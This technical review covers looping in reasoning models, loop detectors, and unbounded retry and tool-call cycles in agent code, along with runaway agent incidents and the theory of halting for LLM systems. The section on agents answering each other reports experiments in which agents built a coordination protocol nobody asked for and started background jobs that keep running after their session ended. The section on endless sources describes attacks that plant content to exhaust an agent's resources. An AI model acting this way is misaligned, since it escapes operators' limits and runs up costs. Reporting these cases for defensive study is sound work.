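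| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size. This seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but the table suggests that the two findings are compatible. Statement loops become rarer with size in both the distilled models and Qwen3. Numerical loops become more common with size in Qwen3, so its total stays at around 30%. The contest problems that Pipis and colleagues used probably cause mostly statement loops.

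Sentence loops also occur mostly in reasoning models. Ordinary chat models looped on digits about as often as the open reasoning models did, but they repeated sentences on fewer than 3% of the problems.

Statement loops and numerical loops also have different triggers. Statement loops usually begin when the model cannot solve the problem and keeps trying. Sentences that start with "But" or "Wait" become frequent, and the network's attention concentrates on those words shortly before the repetition starts. Numerical loops begin when a long run of similar digits fills the recent text. In both cases, the network gives most of its attention to the beginning of the text and the latest tokens, so once the latest tokens are all repetition, further repetition becomes more probable.

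Duan and colleagues found that ideas start repeating before words do. They sorted sentences into 200 groups by how similar the network's internal values were for each sentence. Before a statement loop, the trace began to cycle through the same few groups while the wording still varied, which gives a detector some time to act.

### What a detector can catch

Exact repetition is easy to find. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) describes a program that takes the last 64 characters of a trace and searches backwards for the nearest earlier copy. The distance between the two is the suspected cycle length. The program then checks how far back the cycle goes, and reports a loop if the repeated part covers at least 2,000 characters and three complete cycles.

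Twist and colleagues' rule and the 30-gram rule miss different loops. A 2,000-token cycle can occur only 15 times in a 30,000-token response, which may be too few for the 30-gram rule to detect, while Twist and colleagues' rule requires only three cycles. But if the model numbers its attempts, one word changes each time, so the cycle is no longer exact and their rule fails. The 30-gram rule would still count any unchanged run of 30 tokens.

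Twist and colleagues applied their rule to seven open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, working on programming problems with greedy decoding and a 32,000-token limit. For some pairs of model and problem set, more than half of the responses reached the limit before the reasoning ended. The rule detected a loop in 94% of all traces that reached the limit, but in only 62% of those from OLMo3-7B, so a detector of exact loops would have missed over a third of that model's unfinished traces.

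In contrast, 99% of the traces that passed 16,000 tokens and still led to an answer contained no detected loop. But the rule examines only the end of a trace, so a model that looped for 5,000 tokens, escaped and then solved the problem would count as loop-free. On the problem about letter pairs, OpenThinker3-1.5B did escape from two loops before entering one it didn't escape. An operator who stops every trace at the first detected loop will therefore lose some that would have recovered, and these figures don't show how many.

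A trace without a loop may not finish either. Of the traces that used more than half the limit, 22% had no detected loop. Together, these percentages imply that roughly one in six of the traces that passed 16,000 tokens eventually answered. A 16,000-token limit would have stopped those traces along with the looping ones.

Repeated ideas are harder to catch. The early-warning system of Duan and colleagues scores each sentence using the network's internal values, with a high score meaning that the sentence resembles those in known loops. The system subtracts a reference value from each score and adds the result to a running total, which can't fall below zero. With a reference value of 0.5, a score of 2 raises the total from zero to 1.5, and a score of −1 on the next sentence returns it to zero. Ten scores of 1 in a row raise it from zero to 5. The alarm sounds when the total stays above a threshold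 for several sentences, so one odd sentence doesn't set it off.

Across eight models, the system caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the exact repetition began, by an average of 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. It also raised an alarm on 24% to 34% of the traces that never looped. Duan and colleagues, who call this rate low, tested on about as many looping traces as normal ones, but loops are rarer in most services. If 50 traces in 1,000 loop, a detector that catches 74% with a false-alarm rate of 24% raises 37 correct alarms and 228 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven is correct. The false-alarm rate may be lower on ordinary requests than on LoopBench, but a detector like this is better used to trigger a closer look than to end a run.

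*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a classifier that sorts traces into direct answers, useful reflection, excessive reflection and persistent looping. Its inputs are the network's attention to the prompt, the similarity between that attention and the network's attention to its own output, and the output's length. It scored an average of 89.8% across five models, on a measure that equals the share of correct labels when each trace has exactly one. Because length is an input, some of that success may come from long traces being more likely to loop.

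Both classifiers use values from inside the network. An operator who runs an open model can obtain them, but a customer of a closed model usually can't, and may not even see the full trace.

### Checking after the answer is found

Many reasoning traces that do end continue long after the model has reached its answer, which researchers call overthinking. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested five models by asking for a trial answer at each step of the reasoning. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the first step at which the trial answer matched the model's final one. The models used these tokens to check, rephrase and rederive the result. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) sampled trial answers along the traces of six models and set a reference position for each trace. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning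 came after that position, and the averages for individual models ranged from 41% to 74%.

A program can't use these measurements to stop a trace in time, because they compare trial answers with the final answer, which exists only once the trace is over. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) instead looks for the first sentence after which a program can verify a correct answer. That works in training, where the correct answers are available, but not when a user asks a question whose answer is unknown. The paper also doesn't assume that everything after that sentence is redundant. A check that finds no mistake looks wasteful afterwards, but its result wasn't available before the check was made.

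A program monitoring a model as it reasons can request trial answers and check whether they stop changing, but a stable answer may still be wrong. When a coding agent has a test suite, passing tests are better evidence, though the strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the tests.

Longer reasoning can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Know When to Stop* (2026) cites research finding that in over 67% of such cases, the model expressed doubt about its approach before abandoning it. The word "alternatively" was more than four times as common in incorrect traces from Nvidia's Nemotron models as in correct ones. Such words are easy to count, but they also appear when a model is right to change its approach.

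### Inputs that make traces longer

The length of a trace depends on the input as well as the model, and the person who pays for the run doesn't always control the input. According to research that Zhang and colleagues review, questions that lack necessary information can prolong reasoning because the model keeps searching for a solution that doesn't exist. Distracting calculations or contradictions in the surrounding material can have the same effect. A user can introduce any of these problems by accident, for instance by pasting in two documents that disagree.

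Attackers can deliberately lengthen a model's reasoning to run up costs or slow a service for other customers. If an agent reads web pages or retrieved files, an attacker doesn't have to be the user, because anyone who can write to those sources can add material that makes the agent reason for longer. Attackers who can tamper with the training data may also be able to teach a model to repeat itself. Test inputs came from people who wanted answers, not from attackers, so an operator can't assume that the longest trace in testing is close to the longest in use.

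Prompt instructions shorten traces much less reliably. Twist and colleagues told their models to use no more than 8,000 reasoning tokens. OLMo3-7B exceeded this advisory budget in 22% of its traces, down from 36%, but most models changed much less, and OpenReason-7B exceeded it more often. General requests for brevity cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 17 to 19 percentage points, even though that model had rarely run out of tokens. A limit in the decoding code can instead force the reasoning to end.

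### Whether better models solve the problem

Better models loop less. In Twist and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3 ran out of tokens much less often at 32 billion parameters than at 8 billion. In *ExpConCAD* (2026), which uses language models to turn descriptions of shapes into computer-aided designs, Qwen3.5-27B repeated itself until it filled the context window in 8.5% of samples with one version of the system and 10% with another, whereas GPT-5 never did.

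Pipis and colleagues note, however, that looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but returned with reasoning models. Phi-4, an ordinary chat model, looped very little in their tests, while Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft built from it, looped in 43% of greedy responses. Although the new model was more capable, it had learned from reasoning traces that often backtrack. The researchers also suspect that every model, however large, will loop on some hard problems, though they haven't tested this.

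A benchmark can also miss looping entirely. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't loop on any of the 30 AIME problems and 200 graduate-level questions that Duan and colleagues gave them. Zero loops in 230 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3%, and the same models looped on about 5% of the problems in LoopBench.

Both models date from 2025, but their successors can get stuck too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) has a section on "answer thrashing". *Answer Thrashing*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model that kept writing "81.0 mW" although its reasoning had given 405 or 810, and wrote a complaint about the error each time. In most cases the model eventually recovered and finished the task, but occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer. The blogger thezvi writes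 in *Claude Opus 4.6* that higher effort settings on that model can lead to overthinking, which often turns "I don't know" into a wrong answer.

An operator who switches to a stronger model should therefore expect fewer stuck traces, but the switch doesn't limit how long any one trace can run. At a million calls a day, a loop rate of 0.1% would still leave 1,000 traces a day that only a limit could stop. Many systems also use smaller, cheaper models for some calls, and these loop the most.

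## Finding unbounded retries and tool-calling cycles in agent code

A developer can find unbounded loops around the model's replies by reading the scaffold's code before running it. The code is less useful for judging whether a loop will ever exit, because that often depends on replies and tool results that don't exist yet. The code also doesn't show cycles that pass through something outside it, such as a chat channel or a web page.

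### How to inspect the code

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents without an effective limit. Every agent works in a loop, so looping is not itself a fault. To find the faulty loops, a developer lists every feedback path, identifies what controls whether each one continues, and checks whether a limit covers it.

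Some of the paths to list contain no loop statement, so a search for the word "while" will miss them. Many developers use frameworks, which are libraries that supply the loop of model and tool calls, so a cycle may exist only as configuration. In LangGraph, for example, the developer declares the parts of a workflow as nodes and connects them with edges, and an edge from the tools back to the model creates a cycle. Other paths go through a function that calls itself, an error handler that tries again, or an agent that hands its task to another agent. The developer can ignore loops that do little work, such as one that reads a file line by line. A loop that keeps adding to the message history stays on the list, because it makes every later model call longer.

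Each path continues or stops depending on some value, and the developer has to trace that value to its source. If it is a counter that the scaffold increases on every iteration, the loop is certain to reach its exit. But the value may come from the model (does the reply contain a tool call?), a tool (did the tests pass?), an outside system (has the job on the server finished?) or an error (could the program parse the reply?). In those cases the code has an exit, but nothing guarantees that the run will reach it.

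A budget covers a feedback path if every trip round the path uses up some of the budget. Suppose a writing agent may take at most 10 steps per draft, and a second model reviews each draft and can send it back. The limit covers the writer's own loop but not the loop between writer and reviewer, because the count restarts with each new draft. If the reviewer rejects 100 drafts, the writer can take 1,000 steps without exceeding its limit.

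Most frameworks offer a limit. The OpenAI Agents SDK raises an error when a run exceeds its `max_turns` setting, and LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI have similar settings. Hou and colleagues note that developers may leave such a limit out, disable it or attach it to the wrong part of the program. The developer therefore has to check which limit is in force, including the framework's default if the code sets none, and which loop it applies to.

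### A loop that stops only when the model does

Hou and colleagues' main example comes from the open-source project Bisheng, in the code that sends requests to the model provider Moonshot. Each reply comes with a finish reason, a label for why generation ended. The label "tool_calls" means that the model has requested a tool. In simplified form, the loop looks like this:

```
finish_reason = None
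while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
    reply = call_model(messages)
    finish_reason = reply.finish_reason
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        if call.name == "$web_search":
            messages.add(reply, tool_message(call))
        else:
            break
return reply
```

The feedback path runs from the model call to the list of messages and back to the model call. Whether the loop continues depends on the finish reason, which depends on what the model wrote. In most runs the model probably searches once or twice, writes an answer and leaves the loop, but the code does not guarantee that the loop ends, because the function does not count iterations, limit tool calls or set a timeout.

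What happens in a long run depends on which tool the model requests. If it keeps requesting web searches, the list of messages grows with each pass through the loop, and each model call costs more than the last. Eventually the list exceeds the context window, and if the provider rejects overlong input, the loop would end with an error.

If the model instead calls only some other tool, the list doesn't grow. The `break` leaves the inner `for` loop but not the outer `while` loop, and the finish reason is still "tool_calls", so the program calls the model again with the same messages. Under deterministic decoding, the model would make the same request forever. A counter on the outer loop would cover both cases, because it would increase on every iteration.

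### What a scan of 6,549 projects found

Hou and colleagues automated this inspection in IAL-Scan, a program that analyses code without running it. IAL-Scan translates different frameworks' model calls, tool calls and transitions into a common form and connects them in a graph. It then looks for groups of nodes that execution can revisit. It discards groups that a limit covers and harmless loops, such as stepping through pages of results. GPT-5.5 then reads a code excerpt for each ambiguous candidate and may remove some candidates, but cannot add any.

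The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python repositories from GitHub, all applications that use at least one of eight agent frameworks. They left out tutorials, isolated examples and the frameworks themselves. The graph analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 filtered these down to 74. Two of the researchers then examined each of the 74 independently. They confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects.

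| Pattern | What sends the run round again | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | A reply or result fails a check, and the code tries again | 17 | 10 |
| Tool-call iteration | The model requests another tool | 16 | 11 |
| Multi-agent chat | One agent answers another | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loop | An edge in the workflow leads back to an earlier node | 9 | 8 |
| Message re-entry | A message from the system returns to it as input | 7 | 2 |
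| Delegation or evaluator feedback | An agent hands work over, or an evaluator sends it back | 5 | 4 |

Retries are the largest group, and they are easy to overlook because they look like careful error handling. In the LiteRAG project, the program requests a plan from a model and repeats the request until it can parse the reply and accepts the plan. It ignores parsing errors, so a model that makes the same formatting mistake every time would keep the loop running indefinitely.

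A virtual assistant from Nvidia's AI Blueprints has a similar fault. When the model returns an empty reply, the code adds a message asking for real output and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. Each attempt also lengthens the history.

LangGraph and AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, account for 45 of the 68 failures. Part of the reason may be that many projects use them. Both also let a developer create a cycle through settings rather than a loop statement, which makes the cycle harder to see. In 26 of the 68 cases, the model's output controlled the exit, and in 28 a tool's result controlled a retry. In 23 cases, an exit was missing. (These categories overlap.)

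The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned. Some of the others may also contain such loops, because IAL-Scan can miss a loop if a project has its own scheduler or uses a framework in a way the scanner doesn't recognise.

### How far to trust the scan

In all six false alarms, the feedback path was real, but IAL-Scan missed the limit that applied to it. For example, two workflows kept their counters outside the loop body, and another project relied on a framework's default of three iterations. A developer who finds a loop with no apparent limit should therefore search the surrounding code before calling it a fault.

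Hou and colleagues also tested whether a general coding agent could find these failures. They gave OpenAI's Codex the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had found candidates, with three minutes for each. Codex found 50 of the 68 confirmed failures and raised 140 alerts, using about 34 times as many tokens per project as IAL-Scan. A simpler method, in which GPT-5.5 read Python files one at a time, found 23 of the confirmed failures and raised 183 alerts.

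The comparison favours IAL-Scan because all 68 failures came from its own reports, so it couldn't miss any of them. When the researchers checked 239 places that only the other two methods had flagged, they confirmed seven more failures. IAL-Scan therefore found 68 of the 75 known failures, or 91%, and nobody knows how many all three methods missed. Codex might also have done better with more time, since it reached the time or error limit in 75 projects. Codex is still useful as a second check on IAL-Scan.

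GPT-5.5's filtering varies between runs. In three runs on the same 340 candidates, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. The graph analysis produced the same candidates every time and took under four seconds per project. Across the 264 projects, it found an average of little more than one candidate per project, so a developer checking a single project can skip the filter and read every candidate.

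"Confirmed" here means researchers read the code and agreed that the path could run without a limit. They did not observe runaway runs, so the study does not estimate how often any of these loops fails to stop. An operator may also have a limit outside the repository, such as a spending cap at the model provider.

The study also excludes repetition without progress that can't be inferred from the code. An agent with a 500-step limit passes the inspection even if it spends 490 steps on the same failing command.

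### An agent that repeats itself

Repetition without progress is visible in a run's log. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, distinguishes duplicate steps from cycles. In a duplicate step, the agent makes nearly the same call again although nothing has changed, such as reopening the same part of a file. In a cycle, it may alternate between two calls. The benchmark doesn't count a long run as a defect in itself, because debugging a large repository can take many steps.

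*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured exact repetition by agents on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require long sequences of tool calls. A call counted as a repeat if the agent had already made it with the same arguments and received the same result, so checking a server twice and getting a new status would not count.

Context management can itself make an agent redo its work. Qwen3-8B repeated at least one call in 29.0% of runs when its full history was available. The share rose to 57.3% when the scaffold summarised the history each time it passed 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% when the threshold was 2,048 tokens.

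To find out why, Chen and colleagues prepared two versions of each of 300 summarised histories, one with the record of the latest completed call and one without. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Keeping a record does not prevent every repeat, however. In a quarter of the summarised runs, the agent repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its context. When the summaries included an explicit record of past actions, 52% to 63% of runs still contained a repeat.

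Most of this repetition is wasteful rather than endless. Qwen3-8B's runs with at least one repeat contained 6.5 repeated calls on average. Across six models, 59.5% of runs with repeats failed, against 33.4% of runs without them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. Repeats use up steps that the agent could have spent on the task. But hard tasks may cause both the repeats and the failures, so the comparison doesn't show how many failures the repeats caused.

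*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, which is met when the agent takes the same action in the same state for the third time. This happened in 44 of 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household (30 of these runs failed), 64 of 100 MapReader tasks (61 failed) and 51 of 100 cooking tasks (44 failed). The other 14 ALFWorld runs succeeded despite the repetition, so stopping every run at that point would have lost some successes. The same model had chosen the correct tool in all 200 cases of a test that required only one choice per case, so such tests are little help in predicting whether an agent will go in circles.

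For multi-agent systems, the usual reference is MAST, a failure taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes MAST's data as more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a breakdown of MAST in which step repetition makes up 15.7% of failures and not recognising that the task is complete makes up 12.4%.

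*Think Locally, Explain Globally* also applied MAST to its own agents and found step repetition in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful traces and 59% of its failed ones. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' results because the two measures differ. MAST's label is applied when the agent is judged to have repeated earlier steps, which can include useful second looks during an investigation, while Chen and colleagues counted only calls that returned nothing new. A monitor that counts repeated calls without comparing their results would therefore raise many false alarms.

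According to Chen and colleagues, the coding agent OpenHands flags a run as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. That rule alone would not catch an agent that alternates between two calls. Chen and colleagues also tested a blocker that refuses a repeated call and returns the earlier result instead. In 71.3% of tasks, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. Such a blocker prevents the repeated tool run but not the model call that proposed it.

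Training can reduce repetition. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that had eventually got it out of a loop over the action it had been repeating. This cut the share of runs with a repeat from 57.3% to 6.1% and the average number of steps from 15 to fewer than 5, while the success rate stayed about the same.

An agent can also keep running after it has finished its task. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) calls this a termination miss and lists it separately from step loops. A practitioner surveyed in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) reported agents that had solved the task but kept calling outside services until they hit the services' rate limits. Detecting this requires checking whether the task is done, because the calls may all be different.

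### A loop that nobody was watching

Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, describes a runaway loop in *AI makes mistakes, too* (2026). He had asked the Codex desktop app to revive an ambitious project, and the agent kept reviewing the same data. It ran on a computer that he could reach only remotely, and he didn't check on it because he was travelling with a poor connection. OpenAI charged him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times, for a total of just under $500.

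A budget that refills whenever it runs out does not limit a loop, however small the budget is. Albergotti had never restricted how often Codex could buy more credit, so each time a $5 credit ran out, an automatic payment replaced it. The charges amount to nearly 100 renewals.

The cause of the loop remains unclear. Codex's explanation was that the agent had taken the prompt, which Codex had written, "too literally", but a model's account of its own failure is weak evidence. Inspecting the scaffold's code might not have revealed the problem either, because the missing limit was a setting on the customer's account.

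Other such cases have been reported. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 documented incidents from agents in production, including runaway loops and unlimited retries. Nobody seems to know how common these cases are, and the rate can't be calculated from the catalogue because it leaves out the runs that went well.

### Agents that keep answering each other

A scan can find an unlimited conversation between two agents if both belong to the same program. If they run as separate programs and exchange messages through a chat channel, neither program contains the whole cycle.

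Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, produced such a cycle on purpose. They ran agents around the clock with OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that connects a model to chat, email, files and a scheduler. Someone other than the agents' owner told two of them, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other without being asked, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

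The exchange averaged fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, and its total would fit in half of a 128,000-token context window, so it was too cheap to stand out on a bill. A step limit on each run wouldn't have stopped it, because each answer can start a new run. Only a budget that counts usage across runs would limit this kind of exchange.

The researchers had first tried other ways to cause a loop. They asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and the agent stopped by itself after about three minutes. They then asked it to write the time of each check into a file and to monitor that same file, so that every check would cause another change. Ash started two background programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. Such programs keep running after the agent's run has ended, so a limit on the agent's steps doesn't stop them.

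In another of their experiments, Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it still answered whenever someone new addressed it. The scaffold called the model for every incoming message, regardless of what the model had written before. An agent's statement that it will stop is therefore only an advisory budget.

An exchange that looks endless may also continue because a person keeps prompting the agents. The experiment with Ash and Flux followed an incident in which the owner had shut down an agent to end what looked like an infinite conversation. A person had actually been prompting the agents every few messages. An operator needs a log of what started each run to distinguish this from a loop that the agents sustain on their own.

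These experiments show that such loops can happen with real tools, but not how often they would arise by accident. The nine-day exchange began with an explicit instruction to keep replying. Respondents to the survey in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* reported that circular dependencies also occur in practice. Two agents that each wait for the other's result would use up time without making any calls.

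### Sources that keep supplying new work

A research agent can keep running without repeating anything if each source it reads leads to further topics. If every page leads to five new ones, following the links through four levels from a single starting page takes 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 lookups, and a fifth level adds another 3,125. The agent may be following its instructions correctly, and a detector for repeated calls won't catch this because every call is new and returns new text.

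Security organisations treat this as a way to attack a system. The *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, published in August by the software security organisation OWASP (2026), covers it under "unbounded consumption", which includes any application that doesn't properly control how many resources its users or inputs can consume. The category rose from tenth place in the 2025 list to sixth in 2026, according to the security news site SC Media.

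SC Media also describes a simulation that the security company Forcepoint based on a scenario from the OWASP list. A research agent consulted a source that an attacker had filled with "related topics", and every lookup returned more of them. Without a call budget or depth limit, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. A second agent had both limits and a rule that ended the run when the number of tasks grew too fast. It made one call, which cost $0.02.

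The ratio of 500 to 1 is weak evidence about real attacks. Forcepoint set the cap of 500 calls and the price of $0.02 per call for the demonstration, and a higher cap would have produced a larger ratio. The lookup was simulated, and Forcepoint said it had not yet seen this attack in practice. The simulation does show how the mechanism works, and that a limit on calls or depth stops it even when every call looks reasonable.

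An attacker can also put the extra work directly into an instruction. MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives examples such as asking an agent to translate a text into 50 languages or summarise it 1,000 times. Those requests take a lot of computation but are finite. The entry also describes self-delegation, in which the attacker gets an agent to keep assigning itself new tasks, possibly without end. Shapira and colleagues cite research in which malicious instructions in an agent's input caused endless action loops in more than 80% of attempts.

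Such runs can become expensive without any single request looking unusual, because the agent processes a longer history each turn. In an OWASP example quoted by SC Media, a turn costs about $0.001 at the start of a session and about $0.50 by turn 100. If the cost rises evenly, the session costs about $25, and the last ten turns cost 20 times as much as the first ten. A limit on requests per minute counts all turns equally.

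## Deciding whether a system can be proved to stop without a budget

No method can determine, for every agent that runs code, whether it will stop. A proof that a particular system stops is often possible, but it usually depends on a quantity outside the model that can only decrease, such as the number of files or steps left. Published proofs for agents also tend to assume that every model call ends, which common decoding rules don't guarantee.

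### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will stop. No single method can do this correctly in every case, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work.

To see why, suppose that a checker could solve the problem. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary, which reads a program's text and uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If the checker returns "stops", Contrary loops forever, and if it returns "never stops", Contrary stops at once. The checker's result is therefore wrong when Contrary runs on its own text, so the checker can't exist.

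Rice's theorem extends this to almost every question about what programs compute. It covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which output, if any, a program produces for each input. No method can decide for every program whether it has such a property. One example is producing a correct summary of every document. The theorem doesn't rule out a scanner that checks whether a program contains a counter that stops the loop after 20 rounds, because that is a fact about the code itself.

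Both theorems assume programs with unlimited memory. The standard model of such a program is the Turing machine, which follows a finite list of rules and reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Whether the theorems apply to a language-model system therefore depends on how much the system can store.

### How context management settles the question

Cui and colleagues analyse a system in which the model, the decoding rule and the context management are fixed and deterministic. They show that context management affects the system's computing power more than the model does.

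If the system summarises old text whenever the window fills up, a machine with a constant amount of memory can simulate it. That machine needs space for one window and for the arithmetic of one forward pass, and it reads the input once from left to right. Such a system can't check whether an arbitrarily long text reads the same backwards, because it would have to store the first half.

Cui and colleagues also study a window that moves along a string. The model reads the tokens at the front, the program appends the new token to the end, and the first token drops out. The string stays as long as the input, so the system uses linear space, meaning memory proportional to the input's length. Conversely, such a system can simulate any machine that uses linear space, even with a window of only two tokens.

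A system that can read and write an external memory of unlimited size, or run Python programs, can compute anything a Turing machine can.

Cui and colleagues compare what these systems can compute rather than whether they halt, but we can decide whether a deterministic one halts by counting its possible strings. As with a sliding window, a deterministic system that returns to an earlier string must repeat itself forever. With two possible tokens and three places, there are only eight strings, so a system still running after eight steps has repeated a string and will never stop. The same argument works for any fixed amount of memory.

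No general method can determine whether an agent with a Python tool will stop if its memory can keep growing. Suppose the agent runs whatever script the user supplies and finishes when the script does. A method that could determine for every request whether this agent stops would also solve the halting problem for Python scripts, which is impossible. This is true even if the language model is very simple.

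An operator usually wants to know about every possible input, not just one, and that question can be harder.

| What the system stores | Computing power | Does it stop on a given input? | Does it stop on every input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of older text | At most constant space | Decidable | Decidable |
| A string as long as the input | Linear space | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Unlimited memory, or a Python tool | Turing machine | Undecidable | Undecidable |

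"Undecidable" here means that no single method works for all systems of that type. With linear space, an observer can test any one input by waiting long enough, but can't test them all because there are infinitely many. One can build a system that loops forever exactly when its input is a record of another program running from start to finish. Proving that this system stops on every input would mean proving that the other program never finishes.

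### Why a finite number of contexts helps so little

With 100,000 possible tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100,000 = 10^500,000 possible contexts. A deterministic system could go through all of them before repeating one. At 29 milliseconds per pass, it gets through about 1.1 billion contexts a year, so the first repeat could take around 10^499,991 years. More machines wouldn't shorten the wait, because each pass needs the token from the previous one.

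Actual repeats often come much sooner, and one can use the cycle theorem of Hammouri and colleagues to confirm that a particular run will never end, but only once that run is already stuck. Proving that a system always stops would require ruling out such a cycle for every prompt.

The difficulty remains when the system samples randomly. Du and colleagues showed that a model with finitely many states stops with probability one if every context it can reach has some path to the end. Checking this directly could again involve 10^500,000 contexts.

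Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem is solvable in principle for a computer that receives no outside input. Such a computer must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and a repeated state proves that it will loop forever. But a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 8 billion bits and can be in roughly 10^2,400,000,000 states, so nobody can wait long enough to find out which will happen. Most agents also receive outside input. A web page or a user's message can put an agent into a new state at any time, so returning to an earlier state doesn't prove that it will loop.

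### Whether the model itself is a general computer

Many papers claim that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Cui and colleagues object that most of the proofs let the context window or numerical precision grow with the input. Those proofs describe a series of ever larger models, whereas an operator runs a single model of fixed size.

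*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) avoids that problem by using a lag system, an old and simple model of computation. At each step, a lag system reads the first few symbols of a string, appends the symbols given by the matching rule and deletes the first symbol. If every rule copies the first symbol to the end, the string abc becomes bca, then cab, then abc again. Other rules can change symbols as they move to the end, so the string works as a memory.

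The researchers translated a universal Turing machine, which can simulate any other, into 2,027 such rules. They then found a system prompt with which Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every rule correctly under greedy decoding. Each rule depends on only two symbols, so testing all 2,027 covers every computation the system could perform, provided the model always gives the same output for the same input.

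If each step deletes one symbol and appends one, the string never grows and the system has only linear space. Its memory can grow without limit only if some rules append two symbols. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, use a smaller set of 1,857 rules, of which only 14 append two symbols. Halting is undecidable for this system, but would be decidable for each input without those 14 rules.

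Lewandowski and colleagues repeated the demonstration with an open model, Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, because Google had withdrawn the Gemini model and outsiders could no longer check the result. They also extended it to untrained networks with random weights. They kept each network frozen and trained two smaller networks to translate the rule system's symbols into its inputs and its outputs back into symbols. With vectors of length 64, this worked for all 30 random starting points of each of three kinds of network.

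Training the translators accounts for much of the result in that experiment. But the input translator handles one symbol at a time, so the frozen network still has to combine the two symbols that determine a rule. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model easier to program but doesn't create its computing power.

Lewandowski and colleagues call universality "intrinsic" to decoding, while Cui and colleagues attribute it to context management. Both groups accept that appending one token at a time gives only linear space, but they disagree about where the model ends. In the demonstrations, ordinary code feeds the model two symbols at a time, removes its stop marker and lets the string grow. Lewandowski and colleagues treat that code as part of decoding, while Cui and colleagues treat it as part of the surrounding system.

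Few operators run models this way. Schuurmans and colleagues acknowledge that the method may seem peculiar, because the model learned to predict the token right after its window, while the method adds that token to the far end of a long string. An ordinary chat program that shows the model only its latest tokens has finitely many contexts, so these results don't make its halting undecidable. Halting is undecidable in general for a coding agent that can run Python, whether or not the model is universal.

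### Proving that one particular program stops

Undecidability means that no method can determine for every program whether it stops, but proving that a particular program stops may still be easy. The usual technique is to find a ranking function, a quantity that falls every time a loop runs and can't fall forever. If a scaffold removes one file from a list of 30 on every round and never adds any, the loop ends after 30 rounds.

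The quantity must fall in steps that can't become arbitrarily small. A number that keeps halving falls forever without reaching zero, which is why the halting unit could fail to stop Graves's network. Whole numbers that can't go below zero avoid this problem.

Sometimes one number isn't enough. Suppose an agent has ten tasks and may make three attempts at each. The number of attempts left falls from three to one, then returns to three for the next task, so it doesn't always fall. The pair (tasks left, attempts left) always falls if we compare tasks first, and attempts only when the tasks are equal. It goes from (10, 3) to (10, 2), (10, 1), (9, 3) and so on, and the loop ends after at most 30 attempts.

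A system can be proved to stop even if its list of topics grows. The research agent that found five new topics on every page could number its first topic four, and number each new topic one lower than the topic whose page listed it. If pages for topics numbered zero can't add topics, the agent stops after at most 781 lookups, although 156 of them make its list longer. It would still stop if each page listed an unpredictable but finite number of topics, though nobody could state the maximum number of lookups in advance.

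Language models can help to find these quantities. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) has a model propose a ranking function as assertions in the program's code, for example that the quantity never becomes negative and falls on every round. A separate checker then tests whether the assertions always hold. The model can safely guess wrongly, because the proof depends only on the checker. Any such search will still fail for some programs that do stop, since otherwise it would solve the halting problem.

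### A step counter as the falling quantity

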